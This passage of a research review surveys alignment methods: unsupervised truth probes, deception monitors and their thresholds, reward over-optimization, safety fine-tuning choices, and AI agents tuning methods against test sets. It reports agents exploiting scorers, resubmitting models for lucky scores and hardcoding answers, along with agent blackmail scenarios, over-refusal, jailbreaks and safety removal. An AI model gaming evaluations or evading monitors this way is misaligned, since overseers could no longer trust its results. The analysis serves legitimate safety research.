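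On GSM8K, a model trained on ICM's labels judged 77.0% of solutions correctly, compared with 78.1% for one trained on true labels. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. People find it hard to tell which of two blog posts a man wrote, and human annotators got about 60% right. ICM got 79.7%, compared with 80.5% with true labels.

Wen and colleagues started with α at 50 and lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels. They based this on the speed of the search on the training data, not on validation data, so a team without labels could do the same. However, they seem to have relied partly on true labels to learn how the settings behave in general. They report that a larger α usually gives better labels and that starting with no labelled examples gives nearly random performance, and both findings require knowing the right answers.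 The number of starting labels probably matters little, because on TruthfulQA even eight wrong ones caused only a moderate drop in accuracy.

The comparison with CCS favors the baseline more, because Wen and colleagues report CCS at its best layer and with its better sign on each benchmark. CCS still scored only 67.0% on GSM8K, 63.0% on TruthfulQA and 53.0% on Alpaca, a test of which response is more helpful and harmless. ICM beat these scores by 10, 28 and 15 points. Better tuning of the probe therefore can't close the gap, though some of ICM's advantage may come from fine-tuning the whole model, whereas CCS trains only a small classifier.

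ICM can't find a concept that isn't salient to the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues created pairs of poems and defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. Its labels presumably fit some ordinary idea of poetic quality, and they could still have been coherent and had a high U. A team that checked only U would then have missed the failure.

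The poem task is impossible by design, since nobody could guess the rule from the prompt. Canavan and colleagues' political statements are harder to dismiss, because the prompt did ask about factual accuracy, yet the predictions from bootstrapped prompting matched political leaning better than accuracy. They didn't test ICM, but it may well have the same weakness, since both methods build labels from the model's own predictions, and they cite earlier work in which the two methods produced labels of similar accuracy.

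Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a reward model on 5,000 unlabelled pairs of responses, then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with that reward model. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better in chat and safety and worse in mathematics and coding. Because another reward model scored the assistants, the results are stronger evidence of agreement with Anthropic's existing standards than of correctness on tasks that people can't judge.

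### From easy questions to hard ones

Mallen and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on easy, truthful answers still works when the questions are harder and the model's output is false. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic error when it contains Bob. In the addition task, for example, the error is to raise the first digit of the true sum by one.

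The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They had to choose a layer that would work for Bob without using any of his labels. Later layers often track what the model is about to output, which matches the truth in Alice's case. A probe trained on such a layer can therefore score very well on Alice's questions but repeat Bob's errors.

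Their rule is to take the earliest layer that does almost as well as the best one on held-out easy questions. A layer l qualifies if

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5).

For instance, if the best layer has an AUROC of 0.96, every layer with at least 0.937 qualifies, and the rule picks the first one. This favors layers farther from the output and loses at most 5% of the best layer's advantage over chance on easy questions.

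With this rule, the best probe, a logistic regression on pairs of "yes" and "no" versions, had an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and one trained on true labels for Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe therefore recovered 75% of the gap between those two. When the researchers changed the name but not the difficulty, it recovered 89%.

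The 75% is an average, and the rule worked better on some tasks than others. The same probe recovered 92% of the gap when judging whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, but only 40% on a set of science questions. Excluding the largest model, recovery was 76% when the researchers made a small, restricted change to a model's weights and 69% when they fine-tuned all of them. Someone choosing a layer for a new model would not know which of these cases it resembled.

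Mallen and colleagues proposed the rule partly because their experiments had shown that middle layers generalized better to Bob. Applying the rule requires only easy labels, but they designed it using target results from the same set of models. Unlike Zaveri, they didn't freeze their rule and test it on new data. The 75% figure also doesn't measure how much accuracy an oracle choice of layer would have added.

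CCS depended less on the choice of layer. Across layers and models, its AUROC on easy questions predicted its AUROC on Bob's hard questions well. The same was true of a related method that, much like the PCA probe above, uses the main direction of difference between "yes" and "no" versions. Supervised probes were much less predictable, but they scored higher overall. The unsupervised probes each recovered only 54% of the gap, and a supervised probe at a sensible layer was still the better choice on average.

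Unlabelled target data made the unsupervised probes worse. When the researchers trained them on all the questions, including Bob's and the hard ones, CCS's recovery dropped from 54% to 15% and the other method's from 54% to 36%, even though both had true labels to set their sign. CCS's main advantage is supposed to be that it can train on questions nobody can answer. The result depends somewhat on how the questions are worded. When every prompt for the Mistral model ended in the same standard question, the other method did slightly better with all the data. A team would need target labels to learn which case applied to it.

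These experiments assume that the model is truthful wherever people can check it. Mallen and colleagues note that a deceptive model might instead rely everywhere on a feature other than truth, one that happens to agree with the truth on checkable questions. A probe trained on easy questions could then learn the wrong feature at every layer and still score well in validation.

### Setting the alarm for deception

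AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples, so researchers can report it without choosing a threshold, but a monitor needs a threshold to raise alarms. The easy-to-hard probe has an AUROC of 0.87 on malicious commands. If the scores of safe and malicious sequences are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 1% of safe sequences would catch only about 23% of malicious ones. Among 10,000 sequences, 100 of them malicious, the monitor would catch about 23 and raise 99 false alarms.

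A team can set a probe's threshold using harmless text alone. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) describes probes trained on simple examples of honest and deceptive behaviour by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then tested on more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

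That threshold required no examples of the deception the monitor was meant to catch, but it relies on honest responses in the new setting scoring like ordinary chat. If they scored one standard deviation higher, the false-alarm rate under the same normal model would rise from 1% to about 9%. A team could detect this with some trusted honest responses from the new setting. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the monitor's performance too weak for a robust defence.

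High scores on a few kinds of deception may also not generalize to others. *Liars' Bench* (2025) collects lies and honest responses from four open-weight models in seven datasets. The datasets differ in why the model lies and what the lie is about. The detection methods it tests consistently miss some kinds of lie, especially when it is impossible to tell from the transcript alone whether the model lied.

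Mallen and colleagues tried a detector that needs neither examples of deception nor a choice of layer. They run a probe on every layer and record the typical pattern of outputs for Alice's easy questions. They then measure how far the outputs for each new question depart from that pattern, accounting for how the outputs normally vary together. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95.

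Choosing the threshold is again difficult, because the detector learns what is normal from easy questions, and a hard question that the model answers truthfully may also look unusual. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report only AUROC. A team that set the threshold on easy questions could get many false alarms on hard ones, and would need trusted truthful answers to hard questions to count them.

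### Moving a probe to another model

When developers replace a model, the old model's probes stop working because the new model represents information in different coordinates. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) transfer safety probes between models without any labels for the new one. These probes monitor for toxicity, jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) and similar content, so the paper tests how probes transfer but not whether they detect deception.

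One method first trains a set of probes on labelled data from an old model and finds the directions in that model's activations that at least one probe uses. It then runs the same unlabelled texts through the old model and a new one, and fits a linear map that predicts the old model's position along those directions from the new model's activations. The old probes can then use this map to score the new model's activations.

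The choice of unlabelled text mattered a great deal. The table shows the AUROC of probes transferred from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to one with 3 billion.

| Unlabelled text used to match the models | Toxicity | Jailbreaking | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.596 | 0.523 | 0.966 |
| Conversations from a toxicity dataset | 0.902 | 0.941 | 0.871 |
| All the datasets together | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

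A map fitted on film reviews transferred the sentiment probe well, but the transferred jailbreaking probe was barely better than guessing. Lee and Kondor explain that reviews don't activate the directions involved in recognizing harmful content, so the map can't learn how those directions correspond. The text used to fit the map needs no labels, but it has to resemble text from the target domain. A team that checked the transfer only on sentiment, where labels are easy to get, would have seen an excellent score and missed the failure on jailbreaking.

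Lee and Kondor also propose a label-free warning sign, the fraction of a new probe's direction that lies within the span of the existing probes' directions. Across 18 concepts, its correlation with AUROC on the new model was between 0.74 and 0.80. In a separate test that removed one probe at a time, the fraction was clearly misleading for some concepts. Jailbreaking had a fraction of 0.16 but transferred at about 0.93, while privacy violations had a fraction of 0.21 and transferred no better than chance. The fraction depends only on the old model's probes, so it would be the same whether the matching text was film reviews or safety text. It can indicate that the set of probes is too narrow, but not that the matching text is unsuitable.

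The choice of probes also affects the result. With duplicate texts removed, replacing 16 overlapping probes with a more varied set of 11 raised the AUROC for toxicity on a Mistral model from 0.81 to 0.94. The main results use the 11-probe set. A team without target labels would have some reason to prefer that set, because they could see from the old model alone that many of the 16 probes pointed in similar directions.

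Even with the better set, a probe that did well on one new model didn't always do well on another. The jailbreaking probe scored 0.93 on the smaller Qwen model but 0.67 on Mistral, while the sentiment probe scored 0.97 on both. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, trained on labelled examples, scored 0.98 on the same jailbreaking test. Every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of that classifier's 50 most predictive words, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that a monitor would recognize an attack with unfamiliar wording.

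## How do preference training and safety fine-tuning choose when to stop and which settings to report?

Preference training can make its own measure of success less reliable, a problem that probes don't have. The reward model, which scores responses during training, is itself trained on a limited set of human comparisons. As training changes the language model's responses, they become less like the ones in those comparisons, and the reward model makes more mistakes. The score can then keep rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this *over-optimization*, and a developer who sees only the score can't tell when it begins.

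### How the true reward rises and falls

Human judgments are expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels.

They then optimized against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to raise the proxy score. They measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it doesn't need to be estimated.

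The average gold reward, measured from its starting value, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α governs the early gain, and β governs how quickly the gain wears off. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to random noise in the proxy. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold reward. Such noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly but can't make it fall.

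They think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. A validation set of ordinary responses wouldn't reveal this, because it would contain few answers that long.

For best-of-n, the peak is where the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, equals zero. This gives

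d* = α / 2β, KL* = α² / 4β², R(d*) = α² / 4β.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses. The gold reward is then 1.00 above its starting value. With 1,000 responses the gain would be 0.95, and with 60,000 only 0.66.

Stopping slightly before or after the peak, d*, loses little of the gain. The share lost is (d/d* − 1)², so a 25% error in d loses about 6% of the gain, and stopping at twice d* loses all of it. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d* = exp(α/β − 1).

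### Why the constants need the true reward

α and β describe the gold reward, so a team can't work them out from the proxy score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score kept rising as the gold reward fell, and they couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

In principle, two gold measurements taken before the peak are enough to fit the best-of-n curve, because R/d falls linearly with d. In the example, R/d is 0.75 at d = 1 and 0.625 at d = 1.5, which gives β = 0.25 and α = 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

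The measurements have to be precise, though. If each of the two ratios has a standard error of 0.03, the estimate of β has a standard error of about 0.085, a third of β's true value. A team that underestimated β by this much would go about 35% too far and lose an eighth of the gain.

Some information could come from other models. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and both reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence.

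The stopping point doesn't carry over from one optimization method to another. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimize the proxy reward. A KL limit fitted with best-of-n would therefore stop reinforcement learning much too early.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier, so choosing the penalty's weight poses the same problem as choosing when to stop. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings for reinforcement learning.

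Fresh labels can move the peak. Suppose developers split training into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. Gao and colleagues assume that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. The curve for reinforcement learning becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k),

and its peak is k times as far from the starting model as with one round. They expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short. They also note that their gold reward leaves out another source of error, the difference between the labels people give and what they really want.

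### Later work on the stopping point

Direct alignment methods train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments are used as the gold reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for response length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. To fit the curve, a team would still need a judge it trusts.

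Gao and colleagues had found no clear formula for how the constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the best achievable gain. In their model, the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons includes at most 2M responses, of which a share p is relevant to any one prompt. At best, a model can learn to pick the best of about 2pM responses, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log N). A separate argument limits the gain from a KL divergence of K to σ√(2K). Together these give

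gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound stops rising once K reaches log(1 + 2pM), so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If a large dataset doubles in size, the budget should increase by at most about 0.69 units. Aouad and colleagues also prove that one procedure comes within a constant factor of the bound, but the budget it can use grows only half as fast.

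The share p is hard to measure, though it cancels out when a team adjusts a known budget for a larger dataset. A more serious limitation is that the bound marks where extra optimization stops helping, which may not be where it starts to do harm. In the procedure that nearly reaches the bound, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, so going past the budget wastes effort but doesn't lower the expected gold reward. Real proxies have errors, which can make that reward fall when optimization goes too far.

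Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gain closely followed √log M (R² = 0.992). Growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well (0.990), and the difference was not significant. Growth proportional to √M (0.803) or M (0.571) fitted much worse. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, √log M fitted significantly better than log M.

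They found each peak by trying values of n up to 8,192 and choosing the one with the highest gold reward on the evaluation prompts. This is oracle selection, which is reasonable for measuring the best achievable gain. These fits don't test whether a team that used the formula to set its budget would stop near the peak.

### Stopping with only a bound on the proxy's error

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes a stopping rule that doesn't use the true reward. The rule requires an assumption about how far the proxy reward can differ from the true reward.

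The rule is easiest to understand geometrically. A model's behaviour can be written as a vector, with one number for how often it takes each action in each situation. For a chatbot, these would be the probabilities of each possible response to each prompt. A reward function is a vector of the same length, and the model's expected reward is the dot product of the two. The difference between the proxy and the true reward is then the angle between their vectors, which the team assumes is at most θ.

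Early training steps can move the behaviour vector roughly in the direction of the proxy reward. Later, the easiest improvements run out, for instance because probabilities can't fall below zero. The steps then have to turn away from the proxy's direction, so they gain less proxy reward for the same amount of movement.

If a step is at an angle φ to the proxy, it is at an angle of at most φ + θ to the true reward. The true reward must rise as long as this sum is below 90°. The team should therefore stop when

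φ ≥ 90° − θ.

With θ = 30°, training stops when φ reaches 60°. At that angle, a step raises the proxy reward half as much as a step of the same length straight along the proxy. With θ = 60°, training stops when φ reaches 30°, so a team that trusts its proxy less sets a larger θ and stops sooner.

The rule guarantees that no true reward within the assumed angle falls before training stops. If the proxy gain per unit of movement also declines steadily, the stopping point is the best one in the worst case.

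This caution can sacrifice gains in the true reward. Suppose θ is 30° and the next step is at 65° to the proxy. The rule stops because, in the worst case, the true reward is at 95° to the step, and moving one unit lowers it by 0.09 (for reward vectors of length one). But the same movement raises the true reward by 0.42 if it equals the proxy, and by 0.82 in the best case. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* notes that just past the stopping point, only one of the possible true rewards would fall and most of the others would rise. It also derives an upper limit on the true reward lost by stopping early.

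A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to write out these vectors, so a team would have to estimate φ from samples. It would also have to justify its choice of θ, and labelled comparisons of ordinary responses may be weak evidence about the unfamiliar responses that appear late in training. If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is close to 90°, training stops almost immediately.

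### How four recent papers chose what to report

In safety fine-tuning, a setting that makes a model refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones. Four papers from 2026 illustrate how researchers choose settings and checkpoints given this tradeoff, but they are too few to show how common each practice is.

*Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model to act in a role such as mother or school principal. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to behave as if a written safety policy were in its prompt. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model on new tasks but leaves out the examples that would change its weights most. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares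 six fine-tuning methods for removing a model's safety training and for restoring it.

| Paper | Basis for its settings | Tuning of the methods it compares | Checkpoint reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Score on SafeEdit, for the choice of roles | Two sizes of worked-example prompt; same number of feedback rounds for a list of principles | None, because there is no training |
| Wu and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | After 50 steps for general safety, 100 for medicine, law and finance |
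| Bach and colleagues | Not stated | Best of three values for gradient clipping; not stated for the others | Average over the checkpoints from successive tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Library defaults, with one learning rate for supervised methods and one for preference methods | Same as for its settings | After five epochs |

Bach and colleagues average their results over three random seeds, while Wu and colleagues don't state how many they used. "Not stated" means that readers can't rule out that researchers tuned on test data, but it doesn't imply that they did.

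### Choosing on a reported benchmark

Zhou and colleagues tested 30 pairs of roles on SafeEdit, a safety benchmark, and chose "mother" and "principal". In their full method, the model answers in these roles, and critics in the same roles can send the answer back for revision. They report results on five benchmarks, including SafeEdit.

On SafeEdit, the full method beat the best baseline by only 1.5 points for three of the five language models. Every score in the main SafeEdit results is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 prompts, so the lead would be three prompts. In a separate test on one of those three models, Qwen3-8B, ten sampled pairs of roles averaged 85.8%. In the main results, the chosen pair scored 87.0% and the best baseline scored 85.5%. Most of the lead on this model may therefore come from choosing the pair on the same benchmark.

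The evidence from the other benchmarks is stronger, because Zhou and colleagues didn't use them to choose the roles. On WildJailbreak, a jailbreaking benchmark, the full method reduced DeepSeek-V3's unsafe responses from 81.4% to 3.6%, while the best baseline reduced them to 32.0%. For Gemma3-12B, the full method reached 11.0% and the best baseline 30.0%. Choosing roles on SafeEdit can't plausibly explain differences this large on another benchmark.

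They also tested whether an AI agent would blackmail someone. In one scenario, the "principal" role reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 11%. In the other, the two roles together worked best and reduced it from 36% to 8%. A team with a new scenario wouldn't know which to use. The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 65% to 8%, which combines the first scenario's starting rate with the second's final rate.

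### Tuning the competing methods

Bach and colleagues used oracle selection for one competing method, gradient clipping, which limits the size of each change to the weights. They tried three limits on Qwen2.5-7B and reported the one with the lowest attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe response. Gradient clipping's rate was 31.2%, compared with 10.2% for their own method. This comparison is convincing because oracle selection could only help gradient clipping.

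They don't seem to have given their own method the same advantage. In the main experiments, the method trains on 20% of each batch. In a test on Qwen3-4B, training on 10% gave a lower attack success rate (2.7% against 6.0%) and higher accuracy on the new tasks. All four shares tested gave lower attack success rates than ordinary fine-tuning (16.6%) and random selection (11.8%), so a team could have beaten both without using test scores to choose the share.

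The lead over O-LoRA, which keeps the weight changes for different tasks separate, is less certain. O-LoRA had an attack success rate of 6.8% on Qwen3-4B, and Bach and colleagues don't state how they tuned it. They also tested a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs, which barely reduced the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B, from 36.7% to 33.5%. Readers can't tell whether the penalty is ineffective or its weight was too small.

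Wu and colleagues report that their method has the lowest average attack success rate on all three models in their main comparison. The rate is 15 to 25 points below that of the original models, but only 0.5 to 0.9 points below that of the closest competing method. Different learning rates or training lengths could account for a gap this small. Their method also answers more of the harmless requests than the best of the other trained models, by 3 to 6 points. Readers can't judge either lead without knowing how the researchers tuned each method.

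The way Wu and colleagues selected training prompts for their own method, PolicyAlign, had a much larger effect. They rank prompts by how much the written policy changes the model's behaviour, and keep those at the top. On Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced successful WildJailbreak attacks to 12.4%, from 25.9% with randomly chosen prompts. The four other trained models had rates between 13.2% and 13.7%, so with random prompts PolicyAlign would have come last among the trained methods on this benchmark instead of first. A team could apply the ranking without safety labels, because it uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to its responses. But Wu and colleagues showed its benefit on benchmarks that they also used for the main comparison.

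### Averages and fixed settings

Bach and colleagues average results over several checkpoints, which avoids choosing a favourable one, but a team would deploy only one model. Suppose the attack success rate after each of four tasks is 2%, 4%, 8% and 60%. The average is 18.5%, but attacks on the final model succeed 60% of the time. For their method on LLaMA-3.1-8B, they report an average of 18.3% with a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which they attribute to variation between training stages.

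The order of the tasks mattered more than the choice between the two best methods. When Bach and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on the tasks in two other orders, their method's attack success rate fell from 18.3% to 1.0% and 0.8%, and O-LoRA's fell from 23.3% to 1.2% and 4.0%. Their method had the lower rate in all three orders, but a team that tested only one order could badly misjudge how safe its model would be after another.

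Zhang and colleagues use one learning rate for four supervised methods and another for two preference methods, instead of selecting settings separately for each method. This prevents some methods from being tuned more than others, but a shared setting can suit one method better than another. One of the supervised methods, IA3, trains far fewer parameters than LoRA does, and it barely affected the models' safety. Zhang and colleagues write that IA3 "does not require any hyperparameters", but it still has a learning rate and a training length. A different learning rate might have made it more effective.

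The fixed number of epochs also makes it harder to interpret the finding that LoRA needs the fewest examples to remove a model's safety training. Each run lasted five epochs on between 13 and 390 examples, so runs on the smallest dataset also involved far less training. LoRA may need fewer examples partly because it learns faster at the learning rate used.

For attacks, oracle selection can be the more realistic test. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can try many settings, send the resulting models harmful requests and keep the one that complies most often. Testing an attack at only one fixed setting may therefore understate the danger. A company that tries to restore the safeguards has a harder time choosing settings, because it may not know how the attacker changed the model or which requests now get unsafe answers.

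## What happens when AI agents tune alignment methods against a scored test set?

AI agents can now propose a training method, run it, read its score and revise it hundreds of times without a person involved. Every score an agent sees before its next attempt helps select the final method, so it matters a great deal which evaluations the agents can see. Two 2026 studies from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, differed greatly in which evaluations they let agents see.

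### Nine agents with unlimited scoring

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem that Burns and colleagues had studied. (In this section, "Wen and colleagues" means this team, not the internal coherence maximization team, which Jiaxin Wen also led.) The supervisor and student were Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat responses people preferred.

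The agents started from different suggestions, worked in parallel, and shared their findings and code. After a combined 800 hours and about $18,000, their best method reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23.

The agents never had the true labels, but they could send predictions for the test examples to a remote server as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was essentially "a validation set with an OOD (out-of-distribution) split". Part of it came from datasets that the student hadn't trained on, but the scores that guided the agents included those examples too. The 0.97 is therefore the result of oracle selection, which makes it less informative about generalization.

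One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, needs no true labels to run, but the agents had test scores to guide them when they chose its steps and settings. The method trains a CCS probe on each layer of the student, keeps the layer with the lowest loss, and chooses the sign that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then trains the student mainly on examples where the probe and the supervisor agree. After that, it tries small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that make its predictions more confident and less dependent on the order of the two responses. Finally, it combines the predictions of 16 students trained with different random seeds.

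In an extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random seed, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation of models. Some runs also exploited the scorer or the datasets in ways the researchers had not predicted. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed such behaviour only when the limit was around 10 over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the behaviour returned. The 20 queries that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed their oracle are about twice the limit that worked.

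Luck probably explains only part of the 0.97. Suppose the test set has 1,000 examples, the supervisor and the ceiling are 25 points apart, and an agent submits 1,000 models that each have a true accuracy of 70%. If their errors are independent, the best score will overstate accuracy by about 4.7 points, which adds 0.19 to the PGR. Dwork and colleagues showed in a simulation that adapting to each score can inflate the result further. But the gap between 0.97 and 0.23 is 0.74, almost four times the increase from luck in this example.

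The comparison with the human researchers was also unequal. Two people working around the clock for seven days would have spent 336 hours, less than half the agents' total. The researchers also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Wen and colleagues don't state whether the two researchers tuned against the same test scores. Because the agents had more time, we can't tell whether they won through better research or more attempts.

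### How far the gain carried over

Wen and colleagues tested whether the agents' ideas worked elsewhere by applying two of them to judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best idea had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. The other idea scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on code. This idea depends heavily on the student's own predictions before training, which were much weaker on code.

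The best idea also succeeded on two other tasks, which luck on the chat test set can't explain. But the researchers retuned the hyperparameters for each task and don't state which data or labels they used. They describe two training splits and two test splits for each task, with no separate validation set. They could have tuned on test scores, held-out training examples, or weak labels. If they used test scores, the transfer results also depend on oracle selection.

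Testing on unfamiliar data from the same benchmark isn't enough to catch this kind of overfitting. Wen and colleagues report that methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding datasets also scored well on those datasets' out-of-distribution splits. They recommend letting agents optimize on several datasets and then testing the agents' ideas on entirely new ones.

The researchers also tried one idea at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4. The method uses information such as the supervisor's confidence to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, then combines this estimate with the strong model's own preference to correct the labels. It trains a student on the corrected labels and uses the student's predictions to correct them again. The best configuration improved performance by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Choosing the best configuration tends to make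 a method look better, so selection can't explain the poor result.

According to Wen and colleagues, the method in this trial had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, so it wasn't the one that reached 0.97, although Anthropic describes it as the agents' "most effective method". Wen and colleagues suspect that the trial failed because they measured the strong model's preferences too crudely, by asking it to answer with a single letter. A single trial is weak evidence about the agents' other methods, but so far there is no evidence that the gain carries over to production models.

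### Separate evaluations for optimizing, selecting and testing

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents for each of ten alignment failures look for ways to train the failure out of a small open-weight model. The failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

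The table shows how Chen and colleagues divided the evaluations, with prompt injection as an example. Prompt injection is a failure in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it processes.

| Evaluation | For prompt injection | Can the agents see the score? | What the score decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to five optimized benchmarks | Open-Prompt-Injection and two parts of Tensor Trust | Yes, after every submission | Which methods lead the ranking |
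| One hidden benchmark | InjecAgent, where the model uses tools | No | Which of the leading methods goes on to further tests |
| Petri audit | New scenarios | No | Nothing |

Petri is an open-source tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Chen and colleagues say the hidden benchmark serves as a validation set and Petri as the test.

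For each optimized benchmark, they calculate the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score).

The agents maximize the geometric mean of the shares of the gap that a method closes on each benchmark. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third has an arithmetic mean of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%. A method that fails to beat the untrained model on even one benchmark scores zero. This makes it harder to score well by exploiting one dataset.

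Agents here submit a trained model and never see the test examples, whereas agents in the earlier study submitted predictions. The rules forbid choosing lucky seeds, and a monitor checks each method's code before training. After the runs, another monitor read the agents' transcripts and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky resubmission reached the top three of its ranking, but the researchers didn't report any of these methods as a winner.

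Telling agents about a hidden test may also change what they build. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write programs to find Quran verses in speech transcripts. When the agents had only a visible score, the ones built on OpenAI's Codex wrote 19 to 41 memorized verse numbers into each program. After the researchers added a hidden test set and told the agents about it, the memorized answers disappeared, along with Codex's tenfold lead on the visible score. The researchers also stopped showing the agents the expected answers and isolated the runs from one another, so the hidden test may not have been the cause.

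### Results on the ten failures

On the benchmarks that the agents optimized, the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success), according to a summary by Anthropic. On the hidden benchmark, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The hidden-benchmark result is stronger evidence because Chen and colleagues chose the method by its rank on the optimized benchmarks, without using the hidden scores.

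The methods chosen with the hidden benchmark also made models safer in Petri audits for almost every failure and conversation length. Their gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. One test of the larger models reused the hidden benchmark, so the Petri audits of those models are the more independent evidence.

Optimizing a single benchmark worked much less well. When a team of agents saw only Open-Prompt-Injection scores, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on the other two prompt-injection benchmarks. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment for jailbreaks with three teams, each optimizing a different benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero.

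The single jailbreak benchmarks also rewarded models for refusing too much. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check on harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while methods that passed closed 28.6%. Without the check, the ranking would have favoured models that refused almost everything.

Even with several benchmarks, a higher optimized score didn't always mean a safer model. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by optimized score and audited four from different parts of the ranking. The table shows Petri scores.

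| Model audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Trained with a method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
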